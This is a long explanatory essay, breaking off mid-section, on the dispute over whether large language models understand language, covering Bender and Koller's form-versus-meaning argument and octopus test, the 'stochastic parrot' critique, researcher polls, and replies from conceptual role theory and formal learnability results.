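# The charge that understanding in language models is projected by their readers, and the replies

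## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs and can converse, summarise documents, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand any of the language they produce. Some linguists and AI researchers, notably Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, hold that they do not, and that people who see understanding in the fluent output are projecting it. Their critics reply that meaning may not require the contact with the world that Bender and Koller demand, and that the sceptics underestimate what training on text can produce.

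Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) give a good overview of the disagreement in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, published in PNAS. They write that until quite recently, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. A translation program did not understand either language, and face-recognition software did not know that faces are parts of bodies. LLMs ended that agreement. Mitchell and Krakauer finished the paper a few months after ChatGPT came out, so their comments on the limits of LLMs apply to the models of early 2023.

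### How a language model learns

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network takes in a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the token that actually came next would have had a slightly higher probability. Engineers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the finished network predicts a token, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets each token draw information from the others, so a model can link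 "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, developers then train the model on examples of requests with good responses, and after that on human rankings of its outputs, so that it tends to give answers people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Keller and Eisenmann add two more recent steps: training models to work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, and converting images, audio or video into tokens so that models can process those too. These steps matter to the dispute because the sceptical argument best fits a base model trained only on text, and hardly anyone now talks to such a model.

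### ELIZA and the Chinese Room

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a description of ELIZA, a chatbot that picked out keywords in what a user typed and used fixed rules to turn them into a reply, often a question that a psychotherapist might ask. The program was very simple, but people still believed that it understood them. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) quotes Weizenbaum's observation that people credit a conversational partner with "all sorts of background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability". The ELIZA effect is the tendency to attribute understanding to a machine that shows even slight signs of humanlike language.

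ELIZA is a clear case of projection because anyone can read its rules and see that nothing in them amounts to understanding, which nobody can do with an LLM. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have pointed to another difference: the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with an LLM. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) answers that a better performance may simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. The lasting impression fits both readings, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

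The other standard reference point is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with instructions for working out suitable replies to Chinese messages. The person would seem to understand Chinese to those outside, but Searle argued that the person does not. Philosophers still disagree about what the story proves.

### Two claims in one charge

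The charge that readers project understanding onto LLMs combines two claims. The first is that people would attribute understanding to fluent text whether or not any understanding lay behind it. The second is that predicting text cannot produce understanding. Freire and colleagues address the two separately in their review, asking in one part why people anthropomorphise AI systems and in another whether they are right to.

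Neither claim implies the other. If the claim about readers is entirely correct, a user's strong sense that a chatbot understands is worthless as evidence, since the user would have had it anyway. That still leaves open whether the chatbot does understand. People also attribute thoughts to one another by habit, and they are usually right. Similarly, a proof that text prediction cannot yield understanding would not explain why users believe otherwise. Some might have been misled by a reflex, and others by an advertisement or a theory of meaning.

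People often conflate the claim that readers project understanding onto language models with the claim that the models lack it. Mitchell and Krakauer report the sceptical position that anyone who attributes understanding to an LLM is "a victim of the Eliza effect". This diagnosis assumes that LLMs don't understand, because otherwise attributing understanding to them would not be an illusion.

The claim about machines has a simple version and a more careful one. The simple version is that developers train a model to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which means mistaking the objective a system was trained on for a full description of what the system does. The simple version also leaves out all the training that follows the first stage. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point by comparison with evolution.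 Its objectives are simply survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

This objection mostly misses Bender and Koller's own argument, which takes the careful form and starts from what text contains. On their account, text is form, the observable side of language, while meaning is the relation between expressions and speakers' aims in using them, which concern things outside language. They argue that a learner exposed only to form has nothing to learn that relation from, however elaborate its inner workings. Their thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus and the phrase "stochastic parrot", from a later paper by Bender and others, are attempts to make this vivid.

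### The two camps and the polls

Mitchell and Krakauer cite the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas as one of those who believe LLMs understand. Conversations with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, convinced him that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". The ELIZA effect would predict that impression, so this camp's better evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Two well-known ones, GLUE and SuperGLUE, include tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. OpenAI's GPT-3 did surprisingly well on them, and Google's larger PaLM often equalled or beat people.

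The sceptics in the survey answer that models trained on text have no experience of the world and no mental models of it. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until "the heat death of the universe". Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle". An LLM can use the word correctly, but understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation, and the model can connect it only to other words. The sceptics think fluent output impresses people because nobody has good intuitions about what statistical correlations can produce at this scale.

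Skeptics can point to cases where a high score turned out not to reflect understanding. One benchmark presents a short argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The test-taker must then choose whether the argument is consistent with the statement that grand theft auto is a felony or the statement that it is not. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores. Researchers then noticed that the presence of words like "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they altered the data to remove such cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that for much larger models any test might contain similar correlations, too subtle for people to notice. That may be true, but applying this suspicion to every test would discount any possible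 success in advance. The BERT result is persuasive because researchers identified a specific cue and tested the model without it.

Mitchell and Krakauer's survey takes its figures on opinion from a poll of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran the poll in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, which is how many people completed the poll, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

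Agreement rose from 51% to 67% when the imagined model could also learn from images or sensor data, so for about a sixth of respondents the restriction to text seems to have been the obstacle. Among researchers in the United States, 61% agreed with the text-only statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and correcting for that alone would lower the 51% to roughly 45%. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use whatever definition they thought the field should use, so two respondents could agree about the machines and still give opposite answers.

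All this records opinion in 2022 about a model that might one day exist. The closest update is a poll by Højer and colleagues, who collected answers from 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked which abilities current LLM-based systems lack, and only 36% ticked language understanding. They take this as a change since 2022, and it probably is one, but the comparison is loose because the question concerned existing systems with all their later training and the respondents came from a wider set of disciplines. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks the systems have that ability, since 47% didn't tick embodiment, which a system like ChatGPT plainly lacks. About 71% of respondents denied that current systems are intelligent, so many of them denied intelligence without listing language understanding as lacking.

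### Concepts, and three questions

Mitchell and Krakauer take neither side. In their view, human understanding rests on concepts, which are internal models of categories, situations, events and oneself, linked by causal knowledge. Good models are compressed. They give the example of astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. Each new theory described the planets' motions more simply, and Newton's also gave a cause. Someone with such a model can work from little data, reason about what would have happened if things had been different, and test a guess by acting on the world.

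In 2023 Mitchell and Krakauer judged that LLMs lacked these abilities apart from "limited sparks", and that the models had mastered the patterns of language without the ability to use it robustly in the world. The claim about abilities has held up poorly. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance by LLMs at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are hard to solve without sustained reasoning. How the models produce such results is a separate question, and another of Mitchell and Krakauer's points still applies to it. A psychological test works as a proxy in people because those who pass it tend to have the broader ability it stands for, but a machine with an enormous capacity for correlations might pass by some other route. They call for new tests and for methods that examine the models' internal mechanisms.

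They also raise the possibility that this other route should be called understanding. They compare LLMs with two DeepMind systems, AlphaZero for chess and AlphaFold for protein shapes, which seem to bring an "alien" intuition to their subjects. They suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts". They do not say how good prediction must be to count as understanding, so the proposal is partly about how to use the word.

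Their survey comes down to three questions:

- Is it a category error to speak of understanding in an LLM at all, because associations between tokens are being mistaken for associations between tokens and experience?
- Do LLMs, even without physical experience, form something like the concepts that are central to human understanding, and do larger models form better ones?
- If they do not form such concepts, can their vast systems of correlations still produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding, or even forms of reasoning closed to people?

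*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how much the answers depend on what one takes understanding to be. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of a test. The other computes it from Newton's law, ignoring air friction, and is right on 76%. On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of performance, so the first program does better on this test. On a model-based account, understanding is a matter of what the system has inside, so the second does better, because its equation represents how distance depends on time.

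The question about concepts calls for a model-based answer. Lupyan et al. (2026) answer yes in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* They argue that language carries abstractions that cultures have built up over time, and that a powerful enough learner exposed to it acquires a compressed model of the world, including many of its causal structures. This is close to what Mitchell and Krakauer's own criteria require. The question about equivalent abilities suits an ability-based account. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) partly supports a yes, since it credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but not with the experiential understanding that humans have.

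The suspicion of a category error depends on further requirements, which Chen and colleagues note can be added to either account. For instance, the system might also need to have the right subjective experience, or to have acquired its abilities through the right causal connection to the thing understood. The tickle example relies on the requirement of experience. Bender and Koller rely on the causal requirement, since they object that nothing in the training ties words to what speakers use them for. They also expect the missing tie to affect what a system can do, so part of their case can be tested.

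## The case that readers supply the understanding

By 2020, papers in natural language processing often described language models as understanding text. The paper that introduced BERT, for example, described training "a model that understands sentence relationships". In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) call such wording a gross overclaim if it refers to anything like human understanding. They also argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

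### Form, meaning and intent

Form includes marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth and hands. People produce it for a purpose, such as to get a window opened, to find out when Malala Yousafzai was born, or just to have company. Bender and Koller call these purposes communicative intents and stress that they concern something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world.

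They then define meaning as a relation, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents. Each member of *M* is a pair (*e*, *i*) of an expression and an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

The same words can serve many intents, so Bender and Koller put a middle step between the two. A second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, which stays constant wherever people use it. A speaker with intent *i* picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the occasion. The listener works back to *s*, then uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to guess *i*. Even between people, then, the listener has to infer much of what the speaker intends. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning includes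 only the name, and the listener has to work out that she should put a hand inside her coat.

The argument from form is that a language model's training data contains only members of *E*, while learning which intents go with which expressions requires some evidence about the intents. More text only adds more expressions. Bender and Koller borrow a comparison from Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more Chinese. They also build on Searle's Chinese Room. Searle gave his man a finished set of rules, and Bender and Koller ask how anyone could have arrived at those rules with access only to form.

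### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts. But it has never seen the objects A and B discuss, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of things.

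One day the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk probably goes well, because its purpose is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it may recognise that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this is only because "A does all the work in attributing meaning to O's response". She knows that people who write English usually mean something by it, so she gives the words their ordinary English meaning and uses what she believes about B to guess what B meant.

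Finally a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't give a useful answer, because that would require connecting words to real objects and reasoning about them. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail the test at this point, provided A survived long enough to notice the deception.

The bear episode matters more to the argument than the earlier ones. A can read good sense into a vague compliment, but reading a useless reply charitably won't help A build a weapon. If readers supply all the understanding, there should be requests like this one where the reader's interpretation isn't enough and the system fails.

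### Java, photographs and toddlers

The octopus has to do several hard things at once, so Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. The meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs. The model should fail if asked to run a program, because nothing in its training showed what running a program does. In the other case, a model trains on English text and, separately, on many unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculously unfair, and their point is that the unfairness comes from what the training data lacks.

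Proponents also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. In an experiment by Patricia Kuhl, infants learning English came to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not after hearing Mandarin on television or radio. This evidence is weaker than it looks because television pairs words with pictures, so those children had more than form and still did not learn. The results suggest that children need interaction, which is different from contact with the things words refer to. Children might also need help that a learner with trillions of words does not.

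The evidence from machines in 2020 was better. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that BERT's score on the argument test with the felons and the stolen car collapsed once they removed the cues. They did this by adding a version of each item with one part negated, so that words like "not" appeared equally often with each answer. Another group, led by Tom McCoy, found that BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another largely by how much their words overlapped. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer" share every word, but neither implies the other. BERT did significantly worse than chance on a dataset full of pairs like this. These results are good evidence that a high score can come from surface cues, but they cover only BERT on particular tests.

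### The parrot

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) shifted the emphasis from the machine to the reader. Most of the paper is about other subjects, including the environmental impact of large models and the biases in text scraped from the web. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage about why generated text seems coherent.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues start from the observation that people understand one another by modelling each other's beliefs and intentions. Even when the writer is a stranger, readers build a partial picture of who the writer is and what they both take for granted. Readers do the same when a machine produced the text. As an example, they print GPT-3's continuation of some questions about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The output is a long, confident biography of the group's leader, in the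 expected format and on topic throughout. They call such text only "seemingly coherent", because in their view coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model has no communicative intent and no picture of the world or of its reader. It describes the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability.

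Critics worry about this projection because readers act on what they think someone meant. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The software garbled what he meant, and its fluent output gave readers no hint of the error. When a language model generates text, there may be no one who meant anything by it.

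### What explaining the impression can and cannot show

This is a convincing account of why people would see understanding in a chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether they are mistaken. Suppose that a user would come away feeling understood 90% of the time whether or not the chatbot understood her. The feeling then favours neither hypothesis, so she should give the same odds that the chatbot understands after the conversation as she did before.

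The octopus story illustrates this. If B were back on the line, A would interpret his messages just as she interprets the octopus's, making the same assumptions about the sender's intent and knowledge. She reads actively in both cases, so her reading can't be what distinguishes them. The octopus's replies are empty because it never learned what the words refer to, a claim Bender and Koller support with the argument from form. Bender, Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on this argument. They write that comprehension is an illusion *if* one side of the communication lacks meaning, and they cite Bender and Koller to show that language models lack it.

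A reader can supply the warmth in a sympathetic message and the insight in a vague one, but she can't make a calculation correct or a program run. So the case against current models has to rest on the argument from form and on the failures predicted from it.

### The predictions, six years on

Bender and Koller made predictions and tested them on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When they entered A's plea about the bear, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a more elaborate prompt featuring a survival expert and printed the first five results without selection. One result included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another included the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to appear with "bear" and "stick", but nothing that would help A.

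Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can add three and five, and some have earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. These systems have had a lot of training beyond text prediction, so their success doesn't by itself refute a claim about pure language models. But GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, could already add small numbers in 2020, so the prediction about arithmetic was wrong.

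A defender could say that arithmetic turned out not to need meaning. Bender and Koller argue similarly about translation software trained on unmatched texts in two languages. If it became as accurate as software trained on matched translations, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but perhaps it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This defense is risky because if every task that models master is then said not to need understanding, no performance could count against the theory.

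A better defence is that the web is full of worked sums, so text about numbers carries a lot of information about numbers. That is probably right, but anyone who accepts it concedes that form can teach something about a world outside language, since Bender and Koller describe arithmetic as such a world. It is then an open question what else form can teach. Many people have written about what to do when a bear attacks, so form might teach that too. The octopus had only two castaways to listen to, and many humans in B's position would also have had no good advice about using sticks against a bear.

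Bender and Koller anticipate the objection that there is an enormous amount of text, and answer that quantity is irrelevant. People constantly form new intents, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This follows only if the octopus works by memorising pairs. A child who has learned to carry digits can do sums that nobody has written down. Researchers have to examine models to find out whether training on text produces general procedures like that.

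### Does "trained only on form" still fit?

The argument covers less than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction", and they list several kinds of training that fall outside it:

- Datasets with labels, such as pairs of sentences marked "entailed", tell a model about relations of meaning, so a model trained on them might learn some aspects of it.
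- Photographs and other perceptual data can provide grounding when they accompany text.
- Records of dialogue that mark which exchanges succeeded contain a signal about the proper use of words.
- Unit tests, which are short pieces of code stating what a program should return for a given input, could in principle teach the meaning of Java.

Bender and Koller try to limit the unit-test exception by saying that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. It isn't obvious why. A model that has to predict the expected value in a test will predict better if it works out what the program does, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is. Ordinary GitHub code is therefore not the pure form that the thought experiment needs. Researchers have since used probes to look for this kind of learning in models trained on program text.

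Today's chatbots fall under most of these exceptions. Their later training includes human rankings of their answers, which are close to a record of which exchanges succeeded. Many models also learn from images with accompanying text, which restores the link that the photograph experiment removed. So the impossibility argument, by its own terms, doesn't apply to the systems people now use.

Training on rankings and captions doesn't show that language models understand. Bender and Koller say meaning can be learned from extra data only to the extent that the data represents communicative intent, and a ranking represents very little of it. It records that someone preferred one answer to another, but not what either answer was about. A caption connects "dog" to some pixels, which is a weak connection compared with owning a dog. But that is a difference of degree, and Bender and Koller's 2020 argument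 was about having no connection at all.

### Bender's position in 2026

Bender has not softened her view. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". Later in the article she describes how workers and users rate model outputs and how developers use the ratings to set a model's weights. She presents this as an example of hidden labour and doesn't ask whether it changes what the model has learned from, though by the standards of her 2020 paper it might.

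Bender presents "stochastic parrot" as a description, not a conjecture to be tested. She told the public broadcaster WHYY, as quoted in *Artificial voices sound like us*, that the phrase serves "to make vivid" that these systems don't understand. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she explained in a 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum that the phrase was meant for language models that generate text, not for AI in general, and that it wasn't an insult. But a description can still be false, and her critics reject one part of this one, "without any reference to meaning."

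Her account of the reader has held up much better. In the encyclopedia article Bender writes that to make sense of language "we have to imagine a mind behind the text", and that chat windows and first-person pronouns encourage people to imagine one behind software. Bender and Inie (2026) add in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that companies choose these features and describe their products in human terms. None of this depends on what the models can do. A system with real but patchy understanding might even be more misleading than ELIZA, since its successes would encourage people to trust it where it fails.

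Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, have followed this up with practical advice. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), Bender and Inie recommend describing software by what people use it for and giving the active role in a sentence to people. Some of their substitutions are:

| Common wording | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
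| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

Bender and Inie admit that some of these are clunky, and they invite better ideas for the last one. "The students used ChatGPT" is an improvement whatever one thinks about machine understanding, because it makes clear who did what. Other entries assume the answer to the disputed question. "Conversation simulator", for example, implies that no real conversation is taking place. Bender and Inie cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND", but the name he suggested instead, "G0034", was neutral. He advised them to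 use it and then try to convince people that the code implemented some part of understanding.

### Seven claims under one label

People who call LLMs stochastic parrots can mean at least seven different things. Two sceptics who both use the phrase may agree on little else, and someone who loses the argument on one meaning can switch to another without noticing.

Some of the readings are wrong about current models. An LLM is more than a record of which words tend to follow which. The talk of stitching sequences together suggests otherwise, although Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves distinguish transformers from older programs that predicted each word from the previous few. A model can also take in new information after training has fixed its weights, because it can use facts and corrections that a user supplies in the conversation. LLMs now carry out long tasks and set themselves intermediate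 steps, so the claim that they have no goals is hard to defend as a claim about behaviour. Someone could still deny that these are genuine goals, but would then have to explain what a genuine goal is.

Two other readings are weaker than they were in 2021 but can still be tested. On the first, LLMs lack the internal operations that make up reasoning. On the second, their competence is a brittle by-product of training and will collapse on unfamiliar problems. Success in advanced mathematics counts against both, but less against the first, because a correct proof does not show how the model found it.

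No engineering result could refute the remaining two objections. The first is that understanding requires consciousness or a soul. If it does, test scores are irrelevant, but the objection also has nothing to do with parroting. The more serious objection is that using language means being answerable for what one says. It has roots in a footnote in the 2021 paper, which proposes accountability for the truth of an utterance as a way to tell communicative intent from mere control over a model's output. This is reasonable as a point about responsibility but much less persuasive as one about understanding, because the footnote allows the accountable party to be the organisation that deploys the system. A law that made companies liable for their chatbots' statements would meet the condition without changing anything inside a chatbot.

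Bender and Koller's own argument differs slightly from these seven. They hold that words have meaning only through a connection to things outside language, and that text cannot provide this connection. The first claim is a theory of meaning that philosophers and linguists have long disputed. The second has become hard to apply to models that train on much more than text.

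## The reply that meaning does not require contact with the world

Bender and Koller's argument depends on a theory in which words get their meaning from something outside language. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the theory or think text can meet its requirement. Some hold that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those relations. Others agree that words have to refer to things in the world, but say a speaker can get a word's reference from other people without ever encountering the thing it refers to.

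### Words without referents

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from relations between concepts. They think the octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning, and they give cases in which it doesn't. "Justice" and "wit" have no object to point to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists, and "perpetual motion machine" although none could exist. People can even reason about where the king of San Francisco would live if there were one, and Piantadosi and Hill suggest the Presidio. Two expressions can also share a referent without sharing a meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used both names before they knew that.

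Even for something as easy to picture as a postage stamp, a collection of known examples can't be what fixes the concept. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody learned the word by considering all these possibilities. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. This ties "stamp" to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and when one of these concepts changes, the others change with it. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

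Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of *f* = *m*·*a*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people who know the equation can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it still have meaning.

On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters to have them delivered already has part of the meaning of "stamp". It would have more of the meaning if its internal states for payment, stamps and delivery were connected in the right way. If a user tells such a model that a country has started charging the recipient of each letter instead of the sender, it should infer that senders there no longer need to buy stamps. A model with only a habit of writing "stamp" near "letter" should respond much as it did before. Both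 models could have the same design and training data. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell which meanings a model has from its architecture, training data or objective. One has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can infer gravity from the moon's path. They also cite a mathematical result that it is sometimes possible to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity. This shows that a narrow record can contain more than one would guess, but not that text is such a record. They treat that as an empirical question with an encouraging partial answer.

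Piantadosi and Hill still count reference as one part of a concept's role, but an optional one. On their view, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has other parts. Similarly, people who had never heard of H₂O had only part of the meaning of "water".

### One network, several worlds

A network of relations may fit more than one set of things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise this objection using the word "and", which should be a favourable case for conceptual role theory. On that theory, "and" means what it does because people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". They grant that an LLM follows these rules. But an electrical AND-gate has the same structure. Its output is 1 only if both inputs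 are 1, and 1 might stand for true, for a bright lamp or for high voltage. Even the logical operation is left open, because if 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same pattern describes "or".

Words in a real language have thousands of irregular connections, so most reinterpretations would fail to preserve some of them. Piantadosi and Hill mention a system from 2017 that translated between languages by aligning the geometries of word representations learned from each, with no information about which words matched. Its success would be hard to explain if the geometries could be aligned equally well in many ways, though the system only connected words to other words.

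The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows why relations between concepts are not enough to connect them to the world. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is made of XYZ, not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water", but they were talking about different liquids. This is a counterexample to Piantadosi and Hill's claim that having the right relations between concepts "allows you to determine the reference". It does not refute their more modest claim that relations make up much of meaning.

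It is also unclear whether models have the right sort of relations. A model represents words as vectors (lists of numbers), and training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that conceptual role theorists traditionally want something closer to a theory, with patterns of inference, and that similarity between vectors may not be enough. For example, the vectors for "stamp" and "letter" can be similar without encoding the fact that a stamp goes on a letter.

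Bender and Koller can also reject the whole reply by definition. By their definition, meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, so a network of concepts cannot be meaning, however rich it is. According to Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, Bender has called it a "category error" to credit a system that has seen only form with a grasp of meaning. Michael thinks many AI researchers were unpersuaded because they follow Alan Turing in asking what a machine can do instead of what thinking is.

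Piantadosi and Hill answer the point about intent by saying that a model's words come from internal states with conceptual roles, so the model intends the meanings those roles provide. This answer only works for someone who already accepts that roles provide meanings. They also accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference is the key to meaning, which isn't quite fair, because Bender and Koller's notion of intent is broader than reference.

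### What assertions can teach

Part of this dispute can be addressed by mathematical proof, if one states exactly what the learner sees and what it has to learn. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) did this for a generalised version of Bender and Koller's Java case in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Unit tests contain assertions such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, and programmers usually assert things that are true. Similarly, a reader can learn from the English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that two descriptions refer to the same animal.

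Merrill and colleagues give the learner a very generous version of this evidence. It can query an oracle any finite number of times about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but the oracle never reveals the value itself. The learner then produces a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't query the oracle, receives two of these representations and a context and must determine whether the expressions have the same value there. If the second program is always right, the learner has achieved what Merrill and colleagues call emulation.

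Emulation is possible if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context that allows it. Simple arithmetic is like this. The proof is a procedure:

1. List every possible string of symbols in a fixed order.
2. For an expression such as "2+2", go down the list and ask the oracle about each string until one has the same value.
3. Use that string's position in the list as the representation.

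The search assigns "4" and "2+2" the same number because it stops at the same string for both. It always ends, since every expression matches itself. The procedure is impractical, but it proves that assertions contain enough information to recover which expressions are equal. For a conceptual role theorist, that is a good part of what there is to learn, but it is no progress for someone who identifies meaning with reference. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system can't have meaning in that direct sense.

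Most languages aren't strongly transparent. The variable *x* can be 2 in one program and 7 in the next, and "she" refers to different people in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues show that this kind of variation can make emulation impossible. They construct a family of small Python-based languages, each with a hidden number *M* that may be infinite. Each program has a function that returns whether *n* < *M*, with a different *n* in each program, and the learner has to represent the function well enough to tell when its result equals True.

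Suppose the learner queries the oracle about *n* = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the oracle returns "equal to True" each time. These results fit both an infinite *M* and *M* = 1,001. The learner produces the same representation in both cases, so it will be wrong about *n* = 5,000 in one of them. Making more queries doesn't solve the problem, because *M* could always lie just above the largest *n* tried.

This limit is real but less damaging for language models than it sounds. It concerns a learner that must never make a mistake over an infinite range. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has a maximum, the learner can find *M* quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person with eyes and hands would also fail if these questions were her only way to find *M*, so the example doesn't isolate what contact with the world adds. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages,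 though they expect a similar result to hold there.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) puts bounds on how accurately a learner can recover, from text, what speakers mean in natural conversation, without requiring perfect recovery. The learner again lacks context outside the text, but a person reading a transcript of strangers talking lacks much of that context too.

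### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that reference requires contact with the world. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

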